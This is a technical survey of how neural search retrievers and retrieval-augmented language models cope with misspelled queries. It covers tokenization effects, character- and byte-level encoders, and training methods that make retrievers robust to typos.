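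Qwen3, Linq and GTE are general-purpose retrievers that receive a short description of the task with each query. DIVER and ReasonEmbed had additional training for questions that require reasoning. The results on MS MARCO are below, with the last column calculated from the two before it:

| Retriever | Parameters | Clean nDCG@10 | Drop rate | Misspelled nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 110 million | 0.407 | about 42% | about 0.24 |
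| BGE-M3 | 561 million | 0.384 | about 17% | about 0.32 |
| Qwen3, Linq and GTE | 7–8 billion | 0.437–0.460 | 6–12% | 0.38–0.43 |
| DIVER | 4 billion | 0.314 | about 27% | about 0.23 |
| ReasonEmbed | 8 billion | 0.323 | about 27% | about 0.24 |

The best general-purpose retrievers have become much less sensitive to ordinary typos. With a misspelled query, they rank about as well as Contriever does with a clean one. DIVER and ReasonEmbed do not share this advantage. Their loss is about ten percentage points larger than BGE-M3's, although Li and colleagues call it comparable. After a typo, both models are roughly level with Contriever, which is a small fraction of their size.

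The models differed less on other datasets. On Natural Questions, Contriever again lost the most, about 24%, but the others were closer together. On FiQA, a set of financial questions, the models differed little and the results varied more between random runs.

Query length may explain part of the difference between collections. Li and colleagues point out that changing one word matters less in a long query, because other words convey the same information. They raise this mainly to explain their results for paraphrases, which lowered ranking quality by 13–20% on MS MARCO, with 6 words per query, and by about 3% on HotpotQA, with 17.6. Contriever's results for misspellings also fit this explanation, since queries in Natural Questions have about 9 words. But the collections also differ in subject and number of relevant passages, so the comparison doesn't isolate length. Shortening the same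 queries step by step would be a better test.

A plausible reason the newer retrievers cope better is that large language models learn from huge amounts of web text, which is full of misspellings. Li and colleagues say their results are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it. GTE was the steadiest model across all the changes they tried, but its developers have not published the details of its training, so its performance does little to explain the improvement.

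Larger models seem to lose less ranking quality. Within the Qwen3 family, the loss on Natural Questions fell from 17.4% for the 0.6-billion-parameter version to 10.1% for the 8-billion-parameter version. But later training can apparently remove this protection. ReasonEmbed, which is also built on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, loses more than twice as much on MS MARCO as the general-purpose Qwen3 retriever.

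Li and colleagues also found that models that gave randomly chosen passages similar vectors tended to lose more from misspellings, with a correlation of 0.92 on Natural Questions and 0.91 on MS MARCO. This might be because, when vectors are crowded together, a small shift in the query's vector changes which passages are closest. However, the correlations rest on only seven retrievers, and an experiment gave evidence against a simple causal link. Li and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model to spread its vectors out, which cut the average similarity on FiQA from 0.80 to 0.14, but the model did not become consistently more robust to typos or to the other changes.

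Misspellings are no longer the most harmful change for Qwen3, Linq and GTE. Replacing a word with a synonym lowered every model's ranking quality on MS MARCO by 22–27%, at least twice as much as a typo did for these three. The comparison is somewhat unfair because automatic synonyms can change a query's meaning. Penha and colleagues, who devised the procedure, found that it had turned "dark energy" into "blackness energy".

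### Misspelled questions to systems that search before they answer

Many people now get answers from a language model that first searches for relevant documents. In adaptive versions of these systems, the model decides whether a search is necessary, so a misspelled question can cause errors in both the decision and the search.

Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, tested two methods of controlling retrieval. DRAGIN starts a search when the probabilities of the model's next words suggest that it is unsure. Search-o1 lets the model write its own search queries while it reasons. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it contained the expected answer.

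The largest losses came from spelling errors. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions need facts from more than one document, Search-o1 with the reasoning model QwQ-32B answered 63.4% of the original questions correctly and 50.6% of the misspelled ones. BM25 did the searching in that test. With Contriever instead, the results were:

| Language model and method | Original questions | Misspelled questions | Drop rate |
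|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, DRAGIN | 37.6% | 23.0% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Search-o1 | 20.2% | 9.8% | 51% |
| QwQ-32B, DRAGIN | 26.6% | 21.0% | 21% |
| QwQ-32B, Search-o1 | 59.2% | 45.8% | 23% |

Jang and colleagues conclude that larger models answer better but are not correspondingly more robust. In these four results, however, the larger model loses a smaller share of its correct answers, although the best system still loses 13 points. QwQ and Llama also differ in their training, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

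These questions contain far more errors than the queries in the retrieval experiments, so the results can't show the effect of a single typo. One question reads "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme Mukhyamantri", with five words misspelled and the name of the film intact.

It is also unclear how much of the loss comes from the retriever. With Search-o1, the model can write a correctly spelled search query even if the user's question is misspelled. QwQ-32B lost about 13 points with either retriever, so at least some of the loss may come from the model misunderstanding the question before it searches.

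Misspellings also changed how often the systems searched. With Llama and DRAGIN on the same questions, the number of searches differed from the original number by 93% on average, counting increases and decreases alike. Some of these searches were unnecessary and only took extra time. Skipping a needed search is more serious, because the model then answers from memory when it doesn't know the answer. Jang and colleagues found that spelling errors made this more common, and in the worst case the system skipped a needed search for 9.4% of the questions.

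## Why one wrong character changes a query's encoding, and encoders that read characters

BERT reads a query as tokens rather than letters. Its subword tokenizer, WordPiece, first splits the text into words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. The model stores a vector of 768 numbers for each token. It learns these vectors in training rather than computing them from the spelling, so two tokens that differ by one letter can have unrelated vectors.

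WordPiece leaves a word whole if the vocabulary contains it. Otherwise it splits off the longest token that matches the beginning of the word, then repeats this on the remainder until nothing is left. Splitting lets BERT handle words it has no vector for. *CharacterBERT* (El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "paracetamol", which becomes "para", "ce", "tam" and "ol".

### One typo in WordPiece

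A misspelled word is usually missing from the vocabulary too, so WordPiece splits it in the same way. In an example from Zhuang and Zuccon, "information" is a single token, but "infromation" becomes "in", "fr", "oma" and "tion". BERT looks up four vectors, and none of them is the vector for "information". The first is the vector for the ordinary word "in". Every later word in the query also moves back three positions. To produce a vector similar to that of the correctly spelled query, the model would have to infer the intended word from these fragments.

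Zhuang and Zuccon counted how many tokens a typo changes. They took 6,975 MS MARCO test queries, put one random typo in each and repeated this ten times:

| Tokens that differ | Queries, average of ten runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 803.9 | 11.5% |
| 2 | 2,926.6 | 42.0% |
| 3 | 2,431.6 | 34.9% |
| 4 | 712.4 | 10.2% |
| 5 to 7 | 100.5 | 1.4% |

(The paper's text says the 2,926.6 queries differ in 3 tokens, which seems to be a slip.) The original queries average about seven tokens, so a difference of 2 or 3 affects 29–43% of the input. No typo left the tokens unchanged, which makes sense because a word's tokens spell it out, so two different spellings can't have the same tokens.

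The more tokens a typo changed, the less similar the vectors of the correct and misspelled queries were, and the more MRR fell. The drop in MRR was already large when only one token differed. Some of these single-token typos produce another real word, such as "apply" for "apple", and the retriever then receives an ordinary token with the wrong meaning.

This pattern alone does not prove that the changed tokens cause the loss. Typos that change many tokens may tend to fall in long, unusual words, which matter more to the search. But Zhuang and Zuccon also tested a retriever that reads characters and was trained on misspelled queries, and its losses shrank as the token difference grew. If the importance of the affected words explained the pattern, this retriever's losses should have grown too.

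Some typos leave most of a word's tokens intact. In an example from Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, WordPiece splits "robustness" into "robust" and "ness". The misspelling "robustnessd" keeps both tokens and adds a "d", so the retriever still receives the main part of the word. Because WordPiece works from left to right, an extra letter at the end of a word often does less harm than one near the beginning.

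An attacker could exploit this without access to the search engine. BERT's tokenizer is public, so anyone can run it on every possible edit of a query and pick the edits that break an important word into the most tokens. These edits would probably do more harm than random ones, but they may not include the most harmful edit, as the example of "apply" shows. Zhuang and Zuccon did not test this kind of attack.

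### How much the token count explains

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) compared character errors with missing words across five families of tokenizers, including those of large language models. Changing one character altered 2.7–3.7 tokens, while deleting a word altered only 1.0–1.7.

They also corrupted the queries in SciFact, a test of scientific search, for nine models that turn text into vectors. When each character had a 10% chance of being wrong, the models kept 56–77% of their nDCG@10. When each word had a 10% chance of being missing, they kept 92–97%. The two 10% rates aren't equivalent, because a five-letter word has a 41% chance of containing at least one wrong character. The character errors therefore damaged about four times as many words as the deletions removed.

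Deleting words moved a text's vector about three times as far as misspelling them did, for the same number of changed tokens. The fragments of a misspelled word must therefore still carry some of its meaning. This fits Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas's finding that a retriever does better when an important word is misspelled than when it is missing.

The results for individual models also show that the number of changed tokens only partly predicts how much a model deteriorates. Character errors changed more tokens with SentencePiece, GTR-T5's tokenizer, than with WordPiece, yet GTR-T5 deteriorated more slowly than the other eight models in a test of sentence similarity.

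### Letter trigrams

Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas suggest that retrievers could recover from more typos if they learned vectors for short groups of letters. DSSM, one of the older models in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, already used such groups when Huang, He and colleagues introduced it in *Learning Deep Structured Semantic Models for Web Search using Clickthrough Data* (2013). It puts a mark at each end of a word and cuts the word into overlapping groups of three characters, called trigrams, so "good" becomes "#go", "goo", "ood" and "od#". The model counts the trigrams in the whole query to get a list of about 30,000 numbers, which a neural network reduces to a vector of 128 numbers.

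The correct and misspelled forms of "information" have 11 trigrams each:

| | Trigrams | Number |
|---|---|---|
| In both | #in, inf, mat, ati, tio, ion, on# | 7 |
| Only in "information" | nfo, for, orm, rma | 4 |
| Only in "infromation" | nfr, fro, rom, oma | 4 |

The cosine similarity of the two lists of counts is 7/11, or 0.64. With WordPiece, the two spellings have no token in common.

Short words have less protection because a word of n letters has n trigrams, and a swap in the middle replaces four of them. "Sydney" and "sydeny" therefore share only two of six trigrams, and "wine" and "wnie" share none.

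A word's set of trigrams doesn't fully record the order of its letters, so two words can have the same set. Huang and colleagues found only 22 such collisions in a vocabulary of 500,000 words. Microsoft (2016) gives the example of "bananna" and "bannana" in slides about the model. Confusing these two does no harm because both are misspellings of "banana".

The main purpose of the trigrams was to keep the model small, since about 30,600 of them cover all 500,000 words. They also improved the ranking, with a score of 36.2 compared with 34.2 for a vocabulary of 40,000 whole words, according to another set of slides from Microsoft (2016). The slides give no separate score for misspelled queries. Wu and colleagues' benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of the trigrams either, since DSSM's performance dropped as little with word edits as with character edits.

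### CharacterBERT

CharacterBERT brings a similar idea to BERT, but learns which groups of characters to look for. El Boukkouri and colleagues replaced BERT's table of token vectors with a small network that computes one vector for each word, in five steps:

1. Split the word into characters, up to a maximum of 50.
2. Look up a vector of 16 numbers for each character.
3. Slide 2,048 filters along the word. Each filter covers between one and seven neighbouring characters and gives a high number where it finds the pattern it has learned.
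4. Keep the highest number from each filter, wherever in the word it occurred.
5. Pass these 2,048 numbers through two more layers and reduce them to 768, the length of BERT's own token vectors.

The third step is a convolution, a technique best known from image recognition. The rest of the model is the same as in BERT. "Infromation" now has one vector instead of four, so the words after it keep their positions.

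That vector may still differ considerably from the one for "information". Half of the filters cover seven characters, and every run of seven letters in "information" contains at least one of the two letters that the typo swaps. Narrower filters are less affected because fewer of the runs they cover contain a swapped letter, which is also why most of the trigrams stay the same.

CharacterBERT is slightly smaller than BERT, with 104.6 million parameters compared with 109.5 million, because it does not need 30,000 token vectors. Its initial training took El Boukkouri and colleagues 55 hours, compared with 26.5 for BERT. In use, the two models run at similar speeds, and Zhuang and Zuccon measured only one extra millisecond per query on a graphics processor. The character network takes longer than looking up a vector, but the later layers have fewer vectors to process.

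Zhuang and Zuccon trained two dense retrievers in the same way on ordinary queries, one with BERT and one with CharacterBERT:

| Test queries and score | BERT, clean | CharacterBERT, clean | BERT, misspelled | CharacterBERT, misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, MRR@10 | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.136 | 0.159 |
| MS MARCO, Recall@1000 | 95.3% | 95.0% | 68.8% | 72.4% |
| TREC 2019, nDCG@10 | 0.608 | 0.609 | 0.298 | 0.355 |
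| TREC 2020, nDCG@10 | 0.633 | 0.586 | 0.323 | 0.326 |
| DL-typo, nDCG@10 | 0.722 | 0.716 | 0.283 | 0.297 |

CharacterBERT alone helps only a little. On MS MARCO, a typo lowers MRR@10 by 51% with CharacterBERT, compared with 58% with BERT. Its gains on the misspelled queries of the other three test sets are not statistically significant. On the clean TREC 2020 queries, CharacterBERT is significantly worse than BERT.

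Training also makes a large difference. TCT-ColBERTv2, another retriever in the same experiment, uses BERT and its WordPiece tokenizer but learned from a slower, more accurate model. It had no special training on typos, yet it scored 0.199 on the misspelled MS MARCO queries, well above CharacterBERT's 0.159. Its drop rate was 44%.

### Why the encoder still needs suitable training

An encoder that reads characters can detect the resemblance between "infromation" and "information", but ordinary training does little to make it encode them as the same word. MS MARCO contains very few typos, so the retriever is rarely penalised for placing a misspelled query far from the right passage. It also has to keep some similar spellings apart. "Form" and "from" are only one swap apart, and the letters alone don't show that this difference matters while the one in "infromation" does not. The model needs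 training examples of both misspellings and different words with similar spellings.

CharacterBERT's initial training doesn't teach this directly either. The model learns by predicting hidden words, and El Boukkouri and colleagues hid only words among the 100,000 most frequent. It therefore never had to predict a rare misspelling, though some may have appeared in the surrounding text.

El Boukkouri and colleagues tested CharacterBERT and BERT on judging whether one medical sentence follows from or contradicts another. When they misspelled 40% of the words, CharacterBERT's lead grew from less than one point to about five. Zhuang and Zuccon trained CharacterBERT to rank passages the same way for a query with and without a typo, a method they call self-teaching, and its MRR@10 on misspelled queries rose to 0.263.

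All these results come from random edits, and an encoder that reads characters may be no safer against optimised ones. CharacterBERT computes a separate vector for each spelling, and this kind of sensitivity to spelling made Pruthi and colleagues' character-level classifier easier to attack than their word-level one.

Switching to CharacterBERT also means rebuilding the index. Zhuang and Zuccon tried using it for queries only, with BERT for the passages, and got significantly worse results. They suspect the vectors from the two encoders are too different for training to bring them together.

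### Models that read bytes

CharacterBERT splits the query into words before it reads the letters, so it is still vulnerable to misplaced spaces, as in Halder's example "wisdo mtooth". Byte-level models skip this step. Computers store text, including spaces, as bytes, each with one of 256 possible values. *ByT5* (2021) describes a model that needs only 256 input vectors, one for each value. Substituting one English letter for another changes only one of the model's inputs.

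The disadvantage of reading characters or bytes is that the input is longer. A six-word query with 30 letters and five spaces has 35 bytes but only about seven WordPiece tokens. BERT and most later language models compare every position in a text with every other, so a sequence five times as long requires 25 times as many comparisons. This may be acceptable for a single query, but a dense retriever also has to encode millions of much longer passages.

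Many byte-level models therefore group bytes into chunks. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) describes several kinds, including fixed-size chunks, chunks that end at spaces, and chunks whose boundaries the model learns. However, Edman and Fraser (2026) found in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* that models without grouping were consistently better at tasks that involve manipulating characters.

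Byte-level models cope better with noisy text in several tests outside search. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) reports an average advantage of 8 points over a token-based model trained on the same data when the models had to choose the right continuation of a distorted text. Some of the distortions were much cruder than typos, such as turning the whole text into capitals with spaces between the letters.

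There seems to be little work on byte-level or character-level models in retrieval itself. In the closest comparison, Tao and colleagues trained CANINE, an encoder that reads characters, in the same way as three encoders with subword tokenizers, then measured how well each judged the similarity of two sentences. With 10% of the characters wrong, CANINE lost 30% of its score, while the others lost 45–51%. With 10% of the words missing instead, all four lost 10–15%, so CANINE's advantage is specific to character errors. Its pretraining also differed from that of the other encoders, which may account for some of the gap.

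Other researchers keep the tokenizer but add information about spelling. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), each token's vector is the sum of an ordinary learned vector and vectors for its first 16 bytes. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) computes token vectors from their bytes and reports that typos changed a small language model's predictions less often, though the test had only 110 pairs of prompts and one trained copy of each model. Both methods need less computation than reading bytes, but a typo still causes the tokenizer to split a word into different tokens.

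### Large language models with subword tokenizers

Large language models also use subword tokenizers, so typos split their words too. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is one token, but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". Yet the best retrievers built from such models lose only 6–12% of their nDCG@10 on MS MARCO after a typo, so a model can learn to handle words split this way.

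If these models learned to cope with typos from misspelled web text, they probably learned more than a list of common errors, since the random typos in these tests seldom match the ones people usually make. But size and web text don't guarantee robustness. In Tao and colleagues' similarity test, the 7-billion-parameter retriever E5-Mistral deteriorated faster under character errors than all nine smaller models described above.

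Differences between models with the same tokenizer also suggest that training matters. Tao and colleagues measured how much character errors changed the next-word predictions of 18 language models, on a scale from 0 to 0.69. Scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.36 across all the models, and from 0.27 to 0.36 across the Qwen2.5 models, which share a tokenizer. The two largest Qwen2.5 models had the highest scores. A larger change in predictions doesn't necessarily mean worse answers, but the tokenizer can't explain these differences. It also can't explain why typos reduced ReasonEmbed's performance more than that of the general-purpose Qwen3 retriever in Li and colleagues' tests, since both are built on Qwen3 models.

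## Training a retriever to ignore typos

If robustness depends so much on training, the obvious remedy is to train retrievers on misspelled queries. The examples are easy to make, because a program can misspell any training query, and the passage that answers the original also answers the misspelled copy. It is less obvious what the model should learn from the two versions. Since 2021 researchers have proposed several answers, most of which change the training loss.

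An ordinary dense retriever learns from one clean query at a time. Write s(q, p) for the dot product of the vectors of query q and passage p. Training turns the scores of several candidate passages into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(p | q) = exp(s(q, p)) / Σ exp(s(q, c)), summed over all candidates c

The loss is then L(q) = −log P(p⁺ | q), where p⁺ is the relevant passage. This is the loss used for text classifiers, with passages in place of labels. In their 2022 experiments, Zhuang and Zuccon compared p⁺ with 127 other passages. Seven came from BM25's first 200 results for the query, and the rest belonged to the other 15 queries in the same training step.

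Suppose a clean query gives three passages the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a typo changes these to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If the first passage is the relevant one, the loss is 0.36 for the clean query and 1.20 for the misspelled one.

### A coin flip for each training query

The simplest method leaves the loss alone and changes the queries. In typos-aware training, which Zhuang and Zuccon introduced in 2021, the program flips a coin for each query. On heads it uses the query as it is. On tails a typo generator makes one random edit to one word. If q′ is the misspelled copy, the model minimises, on average,

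½ L(q) + ½ L(q′)

All it learns from the copy is that p⁺ should still come first.

Training on typos removed about half of the damage. On misspelled MS MARCO queries, the dense retriever's MRR@10 rose from 0.141 to 0.219, while its score on clean queries stayed at about 0.30. The drop rate fell from 52.3% to 27.0%. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 24.3%, but the scores in its table yield 27.0%. The table also lists 24.3% as the loss of recall under ordinary training, so the number was probably copied from there by mistake.) For "sydeny climate", the retriever trained on typos ranked the right passage 127th. A user would not see it there, but a re-ranker could now move it up.

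Zhuang and Zuccon trained a re-ranker in the same way, and its MRR@10 on misspelled queries rose from 0.250 to 0.289. Much of that gain probably comes from the retriever, since it now finds the right passage among its first 1,000 results for 86% of misspelled queries, up from 71%.

### Pulling the two queries together

With the coin flip, the model never compares the two versions of a query directly. In *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings*, Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas add a loss that makes this comparison:

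L_con = −log [ exp(s(q, q′)) / (exp(s(q, q′)) + Σ exp(s(q, r))) ], summed over other queries r

This loss has the same form as the passage loss, but it trains the retriever to match a clean query q to its misspelled copy q′ among a set of unrelated queries. The loss falls as the vectors of q and q′ move closer together and the vectors of other queries move away from q. Losses of this kind are called contrastive.

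The contrastive loss alone raised MRR@10 on misspelled queries from 0.151 to 0.194. The coin flip alone raised it to 0.220, and using both raised it to 0.228. A likely reason the contrastive loss helped less is that it does not compare queries with passages. A misspelled query's vector can be closer to its original's than to any other query's and still rank the passages in a different order.

The retriever trained with both methods must still use some information from misspelled words, so its gains don't come only from learning to ignore words it does not recognise. At every level of word importance, it did better with the misspelled words left in than the ordinary retriever did with them deleted.

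### Copying the clean query's scores

Zhuang and Zuccon proposed self-teaching in 2022. They reasoned that the retriever already ranks passages well when the query is clean, so its own scores for the clean query can serve as the answer key for the misspelled one. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

L_KL = Σ P(p | q′) × log [ P(p | q′) / P(p | q) ], summed over the candidate passages p

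For the three passages in the earlier example:

| Passage | Clean query | Misspelled query | Contribution to the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 × log(0.3/0.7) = −0.254 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 × log(0.4/0.2) = 0.277 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 × log(0.3/0.1) = 0.330 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.353 |

The divergence is stricter than the coin flip because it is 0 only if the two queries give every passage the same probability. Suppose training improves the misspelled query's probabilities to 0.7, 0.05 and 0.25. The ordinary loss is then 0.36 for both queries, so the coin flip does not distinguish between them. But the second and third passages have changed places in the ranking, and the divergence is still 0.16.

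The full loss is L(q) + L_KL. L(q) is necessary because L_KL contains no information about relevance, and a model that gave every passage the same score for every query would reduce L_KL to 0. Zhuang and Zuccon also treat the clean query's probabilities as fixed when they compute L_KL, so that only the misspelled query is moved towards the other. They found that this made training more stable and the results slightly better.

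Some later work reverses the roles of the two queries in the formula, so that it mainly penalises good passages that the typo has pushed down instead of passages that the typo has wrongly raised. In the example, this changes the divergence only from 0.353 to 0.345.

With BERT as the encoder, self-teaching scored 0.228 on misspelled MS MARCO queries and the coin flip scored 0.215. With CharacterBERT, which builds each word's vector from its letters, the scores were 0.263 and 0.251, but this difference is not statistically significant.

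On the clean queries of DL-typo, CharacterBERT with self-teaching scores slightly lower than ordinary BERT (an nDCG@10 of 0.706 compared with 0.722), but it scores much higher on the misspelled ones (0.473 compared with 0.283). Zhuang and Zuccon mixed the two kinds of query in different proportions and found that CharacterBERT with self-teaching scores higher overall once 8% of the queries contain typos. Most estimates for web search are higher, at 10–17%. With only 60 pairs of queries, though, the advantage is not statistically significant until about 30% of the queries contain typos.

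### Keeping different queries apart

A misspelled query can also fail because its vector ends up near that of a different query. In *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023) therefore train the model to find the right query for a passage as well as the right passage for a query. A passage about Sydney's weather, for instance, should score higher with "sydney climate" than with "sydney hotels". If the vectors for those two queries are far apart, a typo in one is less likely to move it close to the other.

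Their method, dual self-teaching, has four terms:

L_DST = (1 − β) × [ (1 − γ) L_passage + γ L_query ] + β × [ (1 − σ) KL_passage + σ KL_query ]

L_passage is the ordinary loss for the clean query. L_query is the same loss with the roles exchanged, so the retriever has to pick out the query that matches a given passage. KL_passage is the self-teaching term, and KL_query is its counterpart in the other direction, which trains the retriever to score misspelled queries against each passage as it scores the clean ones. The constants β, γ and σ set the weights. Tasawong and colleagues also make K misspelled copies of each query instead of one, and average both KL terms over the copies.

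They removed terms one at a time from a BERT retriever trained with 40 copies per query:

| Terms in the loss | MRR@10, misspelled | MRR@10, clean |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.260 | 0.336 |
| Without KL_query | 0.257 | 0.335 |
| Without L_query | 0.251 | 0.337 |
| Without KL_passage | 0.228 | 0.326 |
| Without L_passage | 0.087 | 0.114 |
| L_passage and KL_passage only | 0.249 | 0.336 |

The last row is essentially self-teaching with 40 copies. Self-teaching with one copy scored 0.237 in the same study, so about half of the total improvement to 0.260 comes from the extra copies and half from the two query terms. Dual self-teaching doesn't need all 40 copies. It scores 0.251 with one copy after 18 hours of training, 0.260 with 20 copies after 23 hours, and the same 0.260 with 40 copies after 31 hours.

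One term in L_DST still ignores the misspelled copies. L_query accepts only the clean query as the right match for a passage, although every copy is an equally good match. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning*, replace it with a loss that accepts all of them. If x is the passage, the set Y contains its clean query and all the misspelled copies, and r stands for unrelated queries, the loss is

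L_multi = −(1/|Y|) × Σ log [ exp(s(x, y)) / (exp(s(x, y)) + Σ exp(s(x, r))) ]

where the outer sum runs over every y in Y and |Y| is the number of queries in it. Each right match competes only with the unrelated queries. If the copies competed with one another as well, the model would have a reason to push them apart.

The effect depends on what else the training contains. A retriever trained in both directions on clean queries alone scored 0.140 on misspelled ones, the same as one trained only to find passages. Keeping queries apart therefore doesn't help until the model has seen typos. Accepting misspelled copies of queries as matches raised the score to 0.213. Adding this change to dual self-teaching, which already uses the copies elsewhere, barely raised MRR@10 (0.259 to 0.261), but Recall@1000 rose significantly, from 89.3% to 90.2%.

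### The methods side by side

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the retrievers have had different training. Tasawong and colleagues retrained the main methods with identical settings and tested each on ten misspelled versions of the MS MARCO queries. The scores are MRR@10:

| Training | BERT, clean | BERT, misspelled | CharacterBERT, clean | CharacterBERT, misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
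| Clean queries only | 0.331 | 0.143 | 0.321 | 0.162 |
| Coin flip | 0.334 | 0.227 | 0.326 | 0.258 |
| Coin flip and contrastive loss | 0.335 | 0.234 | 0.330 | 0.263 |
| Self-teaching | 0.333 | 0.237 | 0.332 | 0.274 |
| Dual self-teaching | 0.336 | 0.260 | 0.332 | 0.288 |

Randomly misspelling half of the training queries accounts for about three quarters of the improvement, and all the later refinements together account for the rest. A search company with little time for the problem would get most of the benefit from a few lines of code that do this.

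None of the methods lowers the score on clean queries, perhaps surprisingly, since the model has to use some of its capacity to handle typos. One possible reason is that misspelled copies act as extra training data and keep the model from relying too heavily on exact words.

The table also shows that typo training widens CharacterBERT's lead over BERT on misspelled queries, from only 0.019 with clean training queries to between 0.028 and 0.037 with any of the four typo methods. Reading letters evidently helps more once the model has been trained to use them. With dual self-teaching, a typo lowers CharacterBERT's MRR@10 by 13% and BERT's by 23%.

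A developer could also add any of these loss terms to a larger retriever, but there would be less lost performance to recover. The best general-purpose retrievers built from large language models lose only 6–12% of their nDCG@10 on MS MARCO when a query contains a typo.

### Starting before the retriever learns to search

BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, which contain few misspellings, so typo training has to correct what the model learned earlier. In *Typos-aware Bottlenecked Pre-Training for Robust Dense Retrieval*, Zhuang, Shou and colleagues (2023) present ToRoDer, a method that gives an existing BERT further general training on misspelled text before training it for search.

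A program hides some words of a passage and misspells others. The encoder, a full BERT with 12 layers, reads the result and produces a single vector. A small decoder with two layers receives this vector together with the original passage, in which the program has blanked out both the hidden and the misspelled words. The encoder has to guess the hidden words, the decoder has to guess all the missing ones, and the loss is the sum of the two:

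L_pre = L_encoder + L_decoder

Each part is the average of −log P(correct word) over the words to be guessed. The decoder is too weak to fill the gaps from the surrounding words alone, and the encoder can help it only by putting as much information as possible into the vector, including the correct forms of words misspelled in its input. Zhuang and colleagues then discard the decoder and use the encoder's vectors to represent queries and passages.

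The search training that follows has three rounds. The retriever learns first from the relevant passages and BM25's wrong answers, then from its own wrong answers, and finally by copying a re-ranker's scores for both clean and misspelled queries. Every round includes self-teaching. Zhuang and colleagues report that the finished retriever matches the leading dense retrievers on clean queries, does much better on misspelled ones, and narrows the gap to systems that correct the spelling first. The search training would also help without ToRoDer, so a comparison with simpler retrievers overstates the benefit of the pretraining. But Zhuang and colleagues also compared versions of their own system and found that it needed the pretraining to reach its best results on misspelled queries.

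Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Typos Correction Training Against Misspellings from Text-to-Text Transformers*, teach the model to correct spelling outright. They use T5, which can write text as well as read it. Their method, ToCoTR, misspells about a fifth of the words in a passage, marks each misspelled word with a symbol on either side, and trains T5 to write out the original. The loss is

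L_correct = −log P(original text | misspelled text)

After the correction exercise, the model uses self-teaching to learn to search. The exercise only shapes the vectors, and the model never writes a corrected query in use.

ToCoTR scored 0.344 on clean MS MARCO queries and 0.313 on misspelled ones, a drop rate of 9%. Xie and colleagues also left out one ingredient at a time:

| Version | MRR@10, clean | MRR@10, misspelled |
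|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.344 | 0.313 |
| Without the marks around misspelled words | 0.341 | 0.306 |
| Without the more difficult wrong answers | 0.335 | 0.298 |
| Without correction training | 0.339 | 0.287 |
| Without self-teaching | 0.341 | 0.273 |

Self-teaching contributes more to ToCoTR than the correction exercise the method is named after. The "more difficult wrong answers" are irrelevant passages that a strong retriever had ranked highly, and they help with clean and misspelled queries about equally. Even without them, ToCoTR scores 0.298 on misspelled queries, compared with 0.288 for CharacterBERT with dual self-teaching, but the comparison also reflects the choice of T5. When Xie and colleagues trained on correction and search at the same time instead of one after the other, ToCoTR's score fell to 0.268.

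The same study tested SimLM, a BERT-based retriever with an elaborate training procedure that includes no typos. It scored 0.411 on clean queries and 0.236 on misspelled ones. Despite this 43% loss, it ranks results for misspelled queries about as well as the plainer BERT retriever that Tasawong and colleagues trained with self-teaching. A search engine would need both strong general training and training on typos to give all its users good results.

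### Repairing a finished retriever

All these methods change the passage vectors as well as the query vectors, so the engine has to rebuild its index. *Noise-Robust Dense Retrieval via Contrastive Alignment Post Training* (Campos, Zhai and Magnani, 2023) introduces a method, CAPOT, that avoids this. CAPOT takes a retriever already in use, freezes its passage encoder and index, and retrains only the query encoder. The retraining needs queries but no passages.

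The main term of the loss works with distances between vectors. If f is the query encoder and r a randomly chosen other query,

L_triplet = max(0, ‖f(q) − f(q′)‖² − ‖f(q) − f(r)‖² + ε)

The loss is 0 once the original query's squared distance to its misspelled copy is smaller than its squared distance to the other query by at least the margin ε. If these squared distances are 0.9 and 1.5 and ε is 1, the loss is 0.4.

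When Campos and colleagues trained with this term alone, ranking accuracy collapsed completely, because the passage embeddings stay fixed while the clean and misspelled queries can drift away from them together. They therefore add an anchoring term that grows with ‖f(q) − f₀(q)‖², where f₀ is the original query encoder, to keep the clean queries near their old positions. A third term, on the order of scores, brings a slight further gain.

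The method is fast because queries are short. On Natural Questions, CAPOT took one hour on one graphics processor, while retraining with misspelled queries and rebuilding the index took about 50. The table shows how much retrieval accuracy, the share of queries with a right passage among the first 20 results, fell when the queries contained typos:

| Dataset | No typo training | Retraining on altered queries | CAPOT |
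|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 15.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| TriviaQA | 8.4% | 7.7% | 3.4% |
| MS MARCO | 41.7% | 44.0% | 24.6% |

The 44.0% for retraining on MS MARCO is hard to believe, because in the other studies retraining on misspelled queries greatly reduced the loss on the same collection. Campos and colleagues give the identical figure for typos alone and for all ten alterations they tested, so it may be a copying error. The results for Natural Questions seem more reliable, and CAPOT does as well as retraining on that collection.

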